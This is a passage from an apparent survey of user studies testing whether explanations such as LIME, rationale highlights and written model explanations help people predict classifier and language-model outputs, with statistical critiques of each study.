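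Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations alone. This is a little too strong, because by the second round users have also seen the examples or test items again, and everyone did the round without explanations first. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) criticize this fixed order in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*. A group that went through the material twice without explanations would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

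### Five methods, and little clear benefit

Hase and Bansal used two kinds of data. One was single sentences from film reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative with 81% accuracy. The other was tabular census records, from which a second network predicted with 83% accuracy whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested five kinds of explanation:

- **LIME** approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum, and users see the weights of five features, such as words.
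- **Anchor** gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction will very probably stay the same.
- **Decision boundary** gives a series of small edits that leads from the input to one with the opposite prediction.
- **Prototype** shows the stored training example that the model found most similar to the input, along with the importance of up to six features.
- **Composite** combines the other four.

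None of these is a selector-predictor model. LIME, Anchor and the decision boundary method explain an existing network from the outside. The prototype model is the closest to a rationale model because it explains itself. It converts an input x into a vector g(x), compares this with stored vectors p for each class, and scores class c by its nearest one:

score(c) = max over p in class c of exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²)

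The model predicts the class with the highest score, so the example that the user sees did determine the label. As with an extractive model, though, this guarantee covers only the last step. The user learns which example was nearest, but not why the network placed the two texts close together.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them came back for a second test with new data and a new method. After exclusions for low screening scores or rushing, there were 39 tests with 2,166 responses.

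| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

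*Change in users' accuracy after seeing explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, from Hase and Bansal. The text and tabular columns pool both tests, and the other two pool both kinds of data. Bold marks p < 0.05.*

Only two results showed a clear gain in users' accuracy at predicting the model. LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 points on tabular data, and the prototype model raised it by 9.53 points in counterfactual tests. No method clearly helped on text, the kind of data most rationale models work with.

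Before seeing explanations, users averaged 62.7% on text and 70.7% on tabular data, both above 50% despite the balancing. Users may have learned something from the unexplained examples, or the model may have tended to make mistakes on the same items as people, which would violate the formula's assumption that their mistakes are unrelated.

The confidence interval for LIME on text runs from −8.6 to +10.6 points, so the data fit a sizeable benefit about as well as a sizeable harm. The experiment was too small to establish whether LIME helps people predict text classifiers.

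The prototype model's estimated gain on text was 3.68 points, with a margin of error of 9.67 from 223 responses, so the sample was too small to distinguish the gain from zero. Because the width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, reducing the margin to 3.68 would take about seven times as many responses, or roughly 1,500 for this one method. They would also need to come from more people. The 39 tests covered ten combinations of method and data, so each combination had only about four people, and more answers from the same four would be weak evidence of how other users would do.

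The two positive results, for LIME (p = 0.014) and the prototype model (p = 0.032), are also only suggestive, the second more weakly so. The table contains 20 comparisons, so about one would fall below p = 0.05 by chance even if no explanation had any effect. A strict correction for 20 comparisons would require p < 0.0025, although this is conservative because the columns reuse the same responses.

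### Why an explanation can fail

In one counterfactual item, the model labeled the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version began "Mostly just bothers" and kept the mention of a funny moment. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a smaller negative one, so a user could infer that replacing "sucks" with another complaint would change little. The label stayed positive. Five of six responses from LIME and prototype users were correct after users saw the explanations, compared with three of six before.

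In the other item, the model gave a positive label to a sentence about a "bittersweet film" that was "rich with human events". The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the label became negative. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" was enough for a positive label, but the rule doesn't cover cases where that word is gone. LIME gave each of its five words a weight below 0.04, which gave readers no reason to expect these edits to flip the prediction. Only 7 of 13 responses were right, and no method improved on its earlier score.

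Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations should distinguish what is sufficient for a prediction from what is necessary. Extractive rationales also fail to make this distinction, since a user who sees "disappointed" highlighted can't tell from the highlight what the model would do if the reviewer had written something else.

Some users also said that during the forward test they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples. This may be why the prototype model helped in the counterfactual test, where the explanation appears beside the input, but not in the forward test. A poor forward score can therefore mean that the explanation was uninformative or that people forgot it.

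Hase and Bansal also asked users to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. LIME and the composite got the highest ratings on both text and tabular data. On tabular data, the composite averaged 5.10 but raised users' accuracy by only 0.33 points, so people can apparently find an explanation plausible even when it barely helps them predict the model. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of −2.9 to +5.2 points in the user's chance of being right for text, and −2.6 to +5.3 points for tabular data. These ranges don't rule out a modest relationship, but they don't support using ratings in place of a prediction test.

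### When the user's own answer is no guide

González and colleagues deal with world knowledge by explaining a model that is nearly always wrong, rather than by balancing the items. They call people's reliance on what they already think "belief bias", a psychology term for judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

Two models had to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. One was an ordinary question-answering system that got about 75% of the selected questions right. The researchers trained the other to return the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appears, which gave the right answer only about 15% of the time. People saw each question and passage, marked the span they thought the model would choose, and then saw what it had chosen.

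Without explanations, people did not learn the second model's rule. They marked the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time, even though they saw the model's answer after every question. With gradient-based explanations, which highlighted the ten most influential words, they marked the model's answer 69% of the time. So people can set their own beliefs aside if an explanation gives them a better basis for predicting the model's answer.

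The choice of model also changed which explanation looked best. Integrated gradients (which add up the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one) scored higher than plain gradients with the accurate model, 84% to 79%, but lower with the rule-following model, 58% to 69%. A researcher who tested only the accurate model would have recommended the method that was worse at conveying an unfamiliar rule.

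González and colleagues also object to removing explanations from the test items. They doubt that people can learn a model's behavior from as few examples as Hase and Bansal used, and suspect that users would fall back on their own beliefs instead. In their own experiment, accuracy began to improve at around 15 examples, about where Hase and Bansal's learning phase ended. But they showed highlights on the same items that people had to predict. Ten highlighted words can narrow down where the model's answer is, so part of the gain may come from people finding the answer in the highlight. Removing explanations from the test items avoids this problem but makes the test depend on memory.

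Instructions can help a little to keep participants from giving their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* makes the same comparison with and without explanations for language models, and its participants were asked to predict the answer of a "robot". Researchers can also hide what the labels mean, so that people have no opinion about which is correct. This also seems necessary when language models stand in for people, since *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that they too rely on prior knowledge of the task when labels keep their real names.

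### Editing the text instead of guessing the label

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, chose a task where world knowledge is little help, classifying hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get only about 60% of such reviews right, while the study's simple linear model got 88% right and its neural network, BERT, got 90%. With h = 0.6 and a = 0.9, the formula gives a match rate of 58% for someone who just guesses the true label. People who saw no explanations matched BERT 57.1% of the time.

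The 173 participants first guessed the model's label for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in that label, ideally until the label flipped. The review still had to describe the same stay, so participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but couldn't invent rude staff. The model's confidence updated as they typed. This task is close to counterfactual simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it.

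Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. The explanation groups saw highlights on the training reviews only. A test review followed every two training reviews, which made the highlights easier to remember. Besides LIME and integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues tried explanations from a linear model they had trained to imitate BERT. The linear model matched BERT's label on about 88% of reviews. One group saw highlights based on its word weights, and another also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most toward each label.

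| Explanations during training | Guessed BERT's label | Confidence lowered at test | Labels flipped at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the linear imitator | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| The same highlights plus word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

*Results for BERT, from Arora and colleagues.*

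No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, even though they made an average of 7.5 edits per review and saw the model's response to each one. But the word lists more than doubled the share of labels that people could flip, and helped them lower the model's confidence by an estimated 14.3 additional points (interval 8.7 to 19.9). LIME and integrated gradients brought no clear benefit at test. For the linear model, showing people its true word weights lowered confidence by an estimated 2.9 points more than showing them nothing, a borderline effect (interval −0.2 to 6.0).

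People used the highlights when editing reviews. In the LIME group, 49% of word substitutions were on the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with the roughly 20% that random editing would produce. But they learned little from them that carried over to new reviews.

The people who were best at changing BERT's output were no better than the others at predicting it. Arora and colleagues point out that predicting a label means combining everything in the review, whereas lowering the model's confidence may require knowing only one or two associations. Someone who knows that a certain word counts toward "fake" can delete it without knowing whether the rest of the review counts more toward "fake" or "genuine". An editing test can therefore detect partial knowledge that a guessing test misses.

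The successful explanation, a set of word lists, also differed from a rationale because it described BERT's behavior across thousands of reviews. A rationale highlights part of a single text, so users have to work out the general pattern from one highlighted review after another.

### Both tasks with the same people

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave 340 people both kinds of task. Their neural networks classified wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility from a table of six attributes. They renamed the labels "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people's own views of good wine wouldn't affect their answers. The items also had equal numbers of each predicted label, so users couldn't do well by always picking the same one. This isn't the same as balancing by correctness, but users can't easily guess the true label anyway when the labels are anonymous.

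Participants did 40 forward trials, then 40 in which they changed one attribute to flip the prediction. Half the trials came with an explanation. Depending on the group, the explanation was a small decision tree ("rules"), a list of weights to multiply and add up, or a mixture of the two.

In the forward task, people given rules predicted the mushroom model correctly 78.7% of the time with the tree in view and 63.9% without it. For the wine model, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. For people given weights, having the explanation in view made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues infer that people internalize weights more easily than rules.

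These differences don't measure the total benefit of an explanation. People in the trials without one had already studied it on other trials, so those trials measure what people remember, not what they would know if they had never seen an explanation. The tree was also visible while people made their predictions, and it agreed with the network on 90% of those items. Anyone who followed the branches correctly would have scored 90% without understanding anything more about the network, so the 78.7% partly measures how well people can read a tree.

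The editing task was harder. On the wine data, people flipped the prediction in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. Rules had helped in the forward task when people could see them, but a user can't necessarily work out from a branch that leads to "Type 1" which change would make the network itself output "Type 2".

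## Can people predict a model from the words it selects?

Most of the explanations in the experiments above came from separate methods applied to an existing network. Researchers have run only a few user studies on models that select words and then predict from them. Most of these studies gave people an easier task than predicting the model's label on a new text.

### Reading the label off the rationale

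To evaluate FRESH, Jain and colleagues asked people to make predictions from the rationales, as the model's predictor does. They drew 100 test items from each of two datasets, one of long film reviews and one of reading-comprehension questions that ask whether a proposed answer is true. For each item they prepared rationales from FRESH, from the jointly trained design of Lei and colleagues, from human annotators and from random selection. The model and random rationales came in two forms, a single unbroken passage and scattered words.

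Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, saw only the rationale for each item. They labeled the item and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Three workers judged each rationale, and the majority label counted as the answer.

| Source of the rationale | Reviews: correct | Reviews: confidence | Questions: correct | Questions: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 99% | 3.44 | 87% | 3.50 |
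| Random, passage | 84% | 3.18 | 65% | 2.85 |
| Random, scattered | 65% | 2.09 | 58% | 2.56 |
| Lei and colleagues, passage | 88% | 3.39 | 57% | 2.90 |
| Lei and colleagues, scattered | 84% | 2.97 | 66% | 2.45 |
| FRESH, passage | 92% | 3.31 | 69% | 2.78 |
| FRESH, scattered | 87% | 3.23 | 65% | 2.60 |

*Accuracy against the true label, and average confidence, from Jain and colleagues.*

With FRESH's passages, people labeled 92 of the 100 reviews correctly, about as many as the model would. But they also got 84 right from a random passage. The reviews average 728 words and the rationales keep about 30% of that, so a random passage averages more than 200 words, which is often enough to pick up the critic's opinion. With 100 reviews per method, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it could be due to chance. On the reading-comprehension questions, FRESH's passages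 beat random ones by 4 points, with a margin of error of 13 points. FRESH has a much clearer advantage when the words are scattered (87% to 65%), because random scattered words hardly make sense.

Majority voting also makes these figures higher than a single user would achieve. If three people are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 84% of the time:

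0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

In practice, a confusing passage will mislead several readers at once, so the boost is smaller than this. A single user would probably still do worse than the table suggests.

A bigger limitation is that Jain and colleagues scored the answers against the true label. The study checks plausibility, as they say, but it doesn't measure how often people would predict the model's label. Let h be the share of items that people label correctly and a the share that the model labels correctly. With two labels, the share of items on which people and the model agree is between h + a − 1 and 1 − |h − a|.

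For the film reviews, people's accuracy (h) is 0.92 and the model's (a) is about 0.94, treating its F1 score as accuracy, so people and the model agree on between 86% and 98% of the reviews. For the reading-comprehension questions, h is 0.69 and a is about 0.67, so they could agree on anywhere from 36% to 98% of the questions. The study therefore shows almost nothing about whether people can predict the model on this harder task.

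The workers' confidence isn't conclusive evidence either. On the reading-comprehension questions, they were slightly more confident with passages from Lei and colleagues' design than with FRESH's (2.90 against 2.78), but got fewer answers right (57% against 69%).

### Scoring people against the model's own answers

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, scored people's guesses against both the true label and the model's output. They treat an explanation as a message. An explainer E picks some words from a text x, and a reader L uses them to guess the label C(x) that the classifier gave. Over N texts, the communication success rate is

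CSR = (1/N) Σₙ [C(xₙ) = L(E(xₙ, C(xₙ)))]

where the bracket is 1 if the reader's guess equals the classifier's label and 0 otherwise. The classifier's label also appears inside E because the explainer may know it when choosing the words.

In the test with people, two annotators saw the chosen words from each of 200 film reviews, shuffled into a word cloud. They also worked on 200 pairs of sentences, where the task was to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. For each pair, they saw the second sentence in full and a shuffled cloud of words from the first. The words came from several sources, including the design of Lei and colleagues and a later selector-predictor model by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues that can be trained with ordinary gradients.

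| Source of the words | Reviews: matched model | Reviews: matched truth | Pairs: matched model | Pairs: matched truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weights | 89.25% | 88.25% | 72.00% | 82.75% |
| Lei and colleagues | 79.00% | 75.00% | 74.50% | 86.75% |
| Bastings and colleagues | 83.75% | 80.75% | 79.25% | 87.50% |
| Explainer trained with a simulator | 96.75% | 89.25% | 58.00% | 70.00% |

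*How often the annotators' guesses matched the classifier's label and the true label, from Treviso and Martins.*

On the sentence pairs, annotators who saw words selected by a model of Lei and colleagues' design matched the true label 86.75% of the time but the model's label only 74.5%, apparently because they were working out the right answer for themselves. Jain and colleagues scored annotators only against the true label. Here, that method would have overstated how well people predicted the model by 12 points. On the film reviews, it would have understated this by 4 points, perhaps because the selected words sometimes led people into the model's mistakes.

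Longer rationales didn't lead to better predictions. Lei and colleagues' design selected an average of 39 words per review, and people made worse predictions from these than from the five words with the highest attention weights in an ordinary classifier. The comparison is loose because the two sets of words explain different classifiers, and because shuffling the words breaks up the phrases that Lei and colleagues train their selector to keep together.

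Treviso and Martins got the highest score on film reviews by training an explainer together with a simulator, a simple model that stands in for the reader. The training rewarded the pair whenever the simulator recovered the classifier's label. People who saw fewer than three words per review then matched the classifier 96.75% of the time. This is weak evidence of a good explanation because, as in the hidden-classifier counterexample, the explainer can pick words that reveal the label without showing what it was based on. Treviso and Martins tried to prevent trivial codes for the label by banning very common words and hiding the classifier's label from the explainer most of the time.

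On the sentence pairs, the simulator recovered 93.5% of the classifier's labels from this explainer's words, while people recovered 58%. The explainer and the simulator seem to have learned a code that people couldn't read.

### How much of the text does a reader need?

Researchers usually train selectors to keep rationales short because they assume people find short ones easier to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) doubted this in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* In one example, a model that keeps only 20% of a text gets the label right by relying on "life-affirming", an adjective that sounds positive but doesn't reflect what the text's writer felt. A reader could easily find this rationale confusing.

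The researchers built a selector-predictor model called LimitedInk that lets its user set the length of the rationale, and trained five versions that kept from 10% to 50% of the text. For each of 100 film reviews, they prepared one rationale per version, plus random selections of the same lengths, broken into a similar number of pieces. Then 110 Mechanical Turk workers guessed from these selections whether each full review was positive or negative. No worker saw the same review twice, since they could have pieced it together from several selections. Ellipses of random length replaced the hidden words so that workers couldn't infer the review's length.

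When workers saw 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's rationales and 63% with random words. They completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each, or about 585 answers for each combination of method and length. The 2-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, even before accounting for each worker giving many answers. The shortest rationales were about as uninformative as random words, but the data don't show that they were worse.

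| Share of text shown | Negative reviews: LimitedInk | Negative reviews: random | Positive reviews: LimitedInk | Positive reviews: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

*F1 scores for workers' guesses, from Shen and colleagues.*

Workers did better with longer rationales, but the gain levelled off at around 40% of the text. Shen and colleagues point out that most earlier work on these reviews kept only 10–30%. At 50%, workers recognized 84% of the positive reviews whether they saw LimitedInk's words or random ones. They recognized 78% of the negative reviews from LimitedInk's words and 63% from random words. So at this length, LimitedInk's selection mainly helped people recognize negative reviews. A random half of a negative review may contain enough plot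 summary and polite praise to seem positive.

Shen and colleagues describe the workers as predicting the model's labels, but the instructions asked only for the review's sentiment, and the study used only reviews that the model had classified correctly. In the formula for a user who just guesses the true label, the model's accuracy a is therefore 1, and the match rate equals the user's own accuracy h. This means the study can't distinguish predicting the model from reading the review's sentiment. The five lengths also came from five separately trained models, so the comparison between 10% and 50% is also a comparison between different models.

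The significance test (p = 0.02) compares the average label that workers chose, not their accuracy. With "positive" coded as 1 and "negative" as 2, the average was 1.24 for LimitedInk and 1.32 for random words. A difference in this average means that one group chose "positive" more often, which could happen even if both groups were equally accurate. The reported standard deviations, 0.71 and 0.54, are also odd, because answers of 1 and 2 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5. Workers could also report that a text was empty, and the averages probably include those responses.

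### Guessing which words the selector keeps

Zheng and colleagues tested how predictable a selector's choices are by making text changes so small that one might expect them to have no effect.

The researchers trained two selector-predictor models to rate sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. One used the sampling method of Lei and colleagues, and the other the method of Bastings and colleagues. A program then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a synonym that suited the sentence, such as "slice" for "piece" in "piece of action moviemaking". Graduate students checked 100 of these replacements and thought that 91 kept the same sentiment and that the original rationale would still be adequate in all 91.

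When a replacement left the model's label unchanged, the rationale changed in 22.6% of cases for the sampling model and 33.5% for the Bastings model. These changes usually added or removed only one word.

The two models differed more in where these changes happened. For the sampling model, 78.3% were at the replaced word, as when the selector keeps a word but drops its synonym. For the Bastings model, only 29.6% were, and the others were often five or more words away. Based on these shares and the number of words that changed, 100 replacements caused about 5 changes to *other* words in the sampling model and about 30 in the Bastings model. The Bastings model's changes would be much harder for a user to anticipate than the sampling model's, which a user could perhaps learn to expect.

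The changes fell less often on words that carry sentiment. In the sampling model, adjectives made up 30.6% of the selected words but 20.6% of the changes, while nouns made up 33.6% of the selected words and 42.7% of the changes. Both models had fairly low accuracy, 43.3% for the sampling model and 47.3% for the Bastings model. A stronger model's selector might be more stable, although the Bastings model was less stable than the sampling model despite its higher accuracy.

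In the user study, the graduate students answered 20 questions after seeing the ten real examples. Each question showed a sentence before and after a replacement, such as "strong performance" becoming "solid performance", along with two candidate pairs of rationales. The students picked the pair they thought the model had really produced.

The students got 45 of 80 answers right, or 56%. Eighty answers to 20 questions implies that there were four students. The usual 95% interval is

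0.5625 ± 1.96 × √(0.5625 × 0.4375 / 80) ≈ 0.56 ± 0.11

or about 45% to 67%. People who guessed every answer would get 45 or more right about one time in six, so the result is entirely compatible with guessing. It is also compatible with a modest ability to recognize the model's selections, such as being right 65% of the time. The study does count against the idea that people with this background can do the task reliably after ten examples, since a true rate of 80% would almost never produce a score this low.

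Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students' performance was "basically at the random guess level", which fits the score. They also claim that it confirms a lack of understanding, but the sample is too small to support that. The real uncertainty is wider than the interval because the answers came from so few people. Cutting the margin of error to 5 points would take about 380 answers, preferably from many more participants. More practice might also help, since participants in the experiment by González and colleagues only began to improve after around 15 examples.

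It is also unclear how much failing at this task matters for predicting labels. When replacing a word with a synonym changes the rationale but not the label, a user who expected neither to change would still predict the label correctly.

### Spotting the model's mistakes

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) reports the largest of these experiments on a selector-predictor model. The model rates a comment's toxicity from the words it selects, and during training an adversary pushes it to select every toxic word.

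Whether a comment is toxic is partly a matter of opinion, so the researchers asked participants to predict other people's opinions, which made it possible to score their answers. First, 108 people rated comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with 54 ratings for each comment. Then 480 others judged 48 comments each and predicted what share of the raters had found each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges (0–25%, 25–50% and so on). They earned five cents for each correct prediction.

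Carton and colleagues chose comments so that the model was right on half of them according to older ratings. According to the new ratings, it was right on only 37.5%, so participants couldn't do well simply by trusting it. Different groups saw the comment alone, with the selected words highlighted, with the model's prediction, or with both. Two more groups saw the prediction with different highlighting, either of the single most toxic passage or of toxic keywords from a much simpler classifier.

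| What participants saw | Accuracy | Agreement with model | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and one passage | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
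| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

*Results with 80 participants per group, from Carton and colleagues.*

People who saw the model's prediction were more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose on comments the model had judged correctly and fell on the others. Highlights didn't help them tell correct predictions from wrong ones, since accuracy was 52.5% with the prediction alone and 52.4% with highlights added. Carton and colleagues planned the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, so it might have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one.

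The closest test of whether highlights reveal the model's output is the group that saw highlights without predictions. These participants matched the hidden prediction 43.6% of the time, compared with 43.2% for people who saw only the comment, so the highlights made almost no difference to overall agreement with the model. But nobody asked participants to predict the model's output, and someone could infer it correctly from the highlights and still disagree with it. A prediction test with the same materials might have had a different result.

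Highlights did change the kind of mistakes people made. When people could not see the model's predictions, highlights raised false negatives from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered false positives from 17.9% to 13.3%, and both changes were statistically significant. The model highlights text it classifies as toxic, so a comment it classifies as nontoxic may have no highlights. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted text and neglected the rest, which sometimes contained the evidence of toxicity. When the prediction was also visible, highlights tended to make people less willing to accept a "toxic" prediction but more willing to accept a "nontoxic" one. People can reject a "toxic" prediction after judging the highlighted phrase harmless, but they have no such phrase to check when nothing is highlighted.

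Showing the prediction slowed people down by nearly two seconds per comment, and adding highlights removed this delay. The keywords, which came from a different classifier, removed it about as well as the model's own selections, even though they didn't necessarily fit the model's predictions. At least part of the benefit therefore came from making comments quicker to scan, which highlights can do without explaining the model.

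More convincing highlights might even make mistakes harder to notice. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compared two networks that classify film reviews and give each sentence a weight. One learned its weights partly from rationales marked by people, and the other learned only from the reviews' labels. Both use all the sentences to make a prediction, so neither is a selector-predictor model.

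Mechanical Turk workers saw each review's label and two copies of the review, each with a different network's top three sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label. On 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly, workers preferred the network trained on human rationales in 43.5% of cases and the network trained only on labels in 20.5%, with ties for the rest. In a separate comparison, they preferred the network trained only on labels to randomly chosen sentences by 57.2% to 15.7%. Because the workers were given the label and didn't have to predict it, these results show only how plausible the highlights seemed to them.

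Strout and colleagues also looked at the reviews that both networks had misclassified. The network trained on human rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong label, while the other network highlighted more sentences that supported the right one. They caution that the cases were too few to be conclusive. If the pattern is real, the highlights people preferred would make the model's prediction easier to guess but its errors harder to notice.

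### Highlighting studies from 2025 and 2026

No user study of a selector-predictor model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Several recent experiments do test other kinds of highlighting.

One of them, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found large gains in forward simulation. It introduced a classifier that learns a set of concepts, highlights the words that belong to each, and predicts from how strongly each concept is present. Participants' predictions matched the classifier's labels on 98.3% of beer reviews with explanations and 80.8% without them. For news topics, the figures were 86.7% and 70.8%.

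However, participants saw an explanation of the same output they had to infer, so label leakage could account for much of this. A rival method raised accuracy on the beer reviews to 96.7% but lowered people's average confidence from 4.52 to 4.13. People who understood the model better would presumably have felt more confident, so they may have picked up the label from explanations that otherwise confused them.

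In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) studied whether highlights help people check a language model's answers. They had models mark the key facts in a question and the matching statements in their chains of thought, which users then saw in color. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. They recognized correct answers 84.5% of the time with highlights and 78.8% without, but caught wrong ones only 54.8% of the time with highlights, compared with 72.2% without.

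Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall, because language models are more often right than wrong. If a is the share of answers that are correct, the change in users' accuracy, in percentage points, is

5.66a − 17.38(1 − a)

The net effect on users' accuracy is positive only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Many models would pass that threshold on these tasks, but users would still become less accurate on the answers that needed correcting, and would gain accuracy only where the model was already right. The evidence for the loss is also stronger than the evidence for the gain. If the two groups were about equal in size, the variation among users gives the 5.66-point gain a margin of error of roughly 12 points and the 17.38-point loss a margin of roughly 13.

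Highlights don't always have this effect. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI. Highlighting had no significant effect on how often they followed wrong suggestions, but written reasoning made them do so significantly more often.

Results in older studies may have been weak because the highlights didn't accurately reflect what the models relied on. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed this problem for some of their 200 participants. They simulated an AI that classified line graphs by a known feature, so they could highlight exactly the right region. Participants practiced on 20 graphs, with feedback about the AI's answer each time, and then predicted its answers on 20 more with the highlights still visible. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted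 the AI's answers well above chance.

Some participants predicted the model accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. A highlight shows users where the evidence is, but they still have to work out which aspect of it matters. Unfamiliar graphs may be harder to interpret than words, although people also have no prior beliefs about them to rely on.

Interviews about fake reviews suggest that people have the same difficulty with text. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), all eight participants were confused when they saw only the words that a model found predictive. One "couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted". When participants couldn't find a reason, they ignored the highlights or made up explanations with no basis in the model's behavior. They began to reason about broader patterns of language once they also saw a language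 model's conjectures about why the words were predictive. Most participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), another study of fake reviews, also disliked word highlighting. They suggested highlighting fewer words and adding notes about why those words mattered.

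## Can people predict a model from an explanation it writes?

Unlike a highlight, a written explanation can tell users why something mattered to the model. A reason usually applies to more than one case, so it might also help them predict the model's next answer. But an explanation can also merely repeat the answer. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) showed people crowd workers' explanations and the answer choices for commonsense questions, but not the questions. People still picked the right answer for 43% of the questions in one dataset and 78% in another. One worker's entire explanation of where to find a cheap book was "discount shop retail shop". People can infer the answer "discount store" from that, but it doesn't help them predict the answer to any other question.

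Most studies of written explanations use counterfactual simulation, in which people read a model's explanation of its answer to one question and then predict its answer to a different one. The results depend heavily on how researchers choose the second question.

### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* applied this test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it didn't.

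The test starts with a language model writing follow-up questions that the explanation should help with, ten per explanation in the yes/no task. People read the original question, answer and explanation, and work out how the model should answer each follow-up x′. If they can't tell, that follow-up drops out. Let C* be the set of follow-ups that remain, h(x′) the answer people expect, and o(x′) the answer the model gives. Then

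precision = (1/|C*|) Σ [h(x′) = o(x′)]

generality = 1 − (average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of questions in C*)

where the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and α measures how similar two questions are, for example by the share of words they have in common. Suppose people can infer an answer to six of the ten follow-ups, and the model gives the expected answer to five of those. Precision is then 5/6, or 83%. Generality is high if the six questions cover varied subjects. An explanation that humans don't eat meat has implications for more varied questions than one that Muslims don't eat pork, so it is more general, although it would probably be less precise.

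People in this test predict a model's answer to a new question only if its explanation, together with common sense, *entails* one. The researchers adopted this rule because annotators disagreed about when an explanation was enough to make a prediction. In one example, a model explained that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, so a monkey would not outlive a human. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer about whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it would compare lifespans again. Others thought it wasn't, because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Under the rule, if a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, readers should conclude that it will answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can, even though that answer is absurd. If it explains only that omnivores can eat meat, the researchers leave out the question about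 pigs and chopsticks.

This rule makes people's answers more consistent, though agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Under the rule, precision measures whether the model acts as its explanation implies, which may differ from what an ordinary user would guess.

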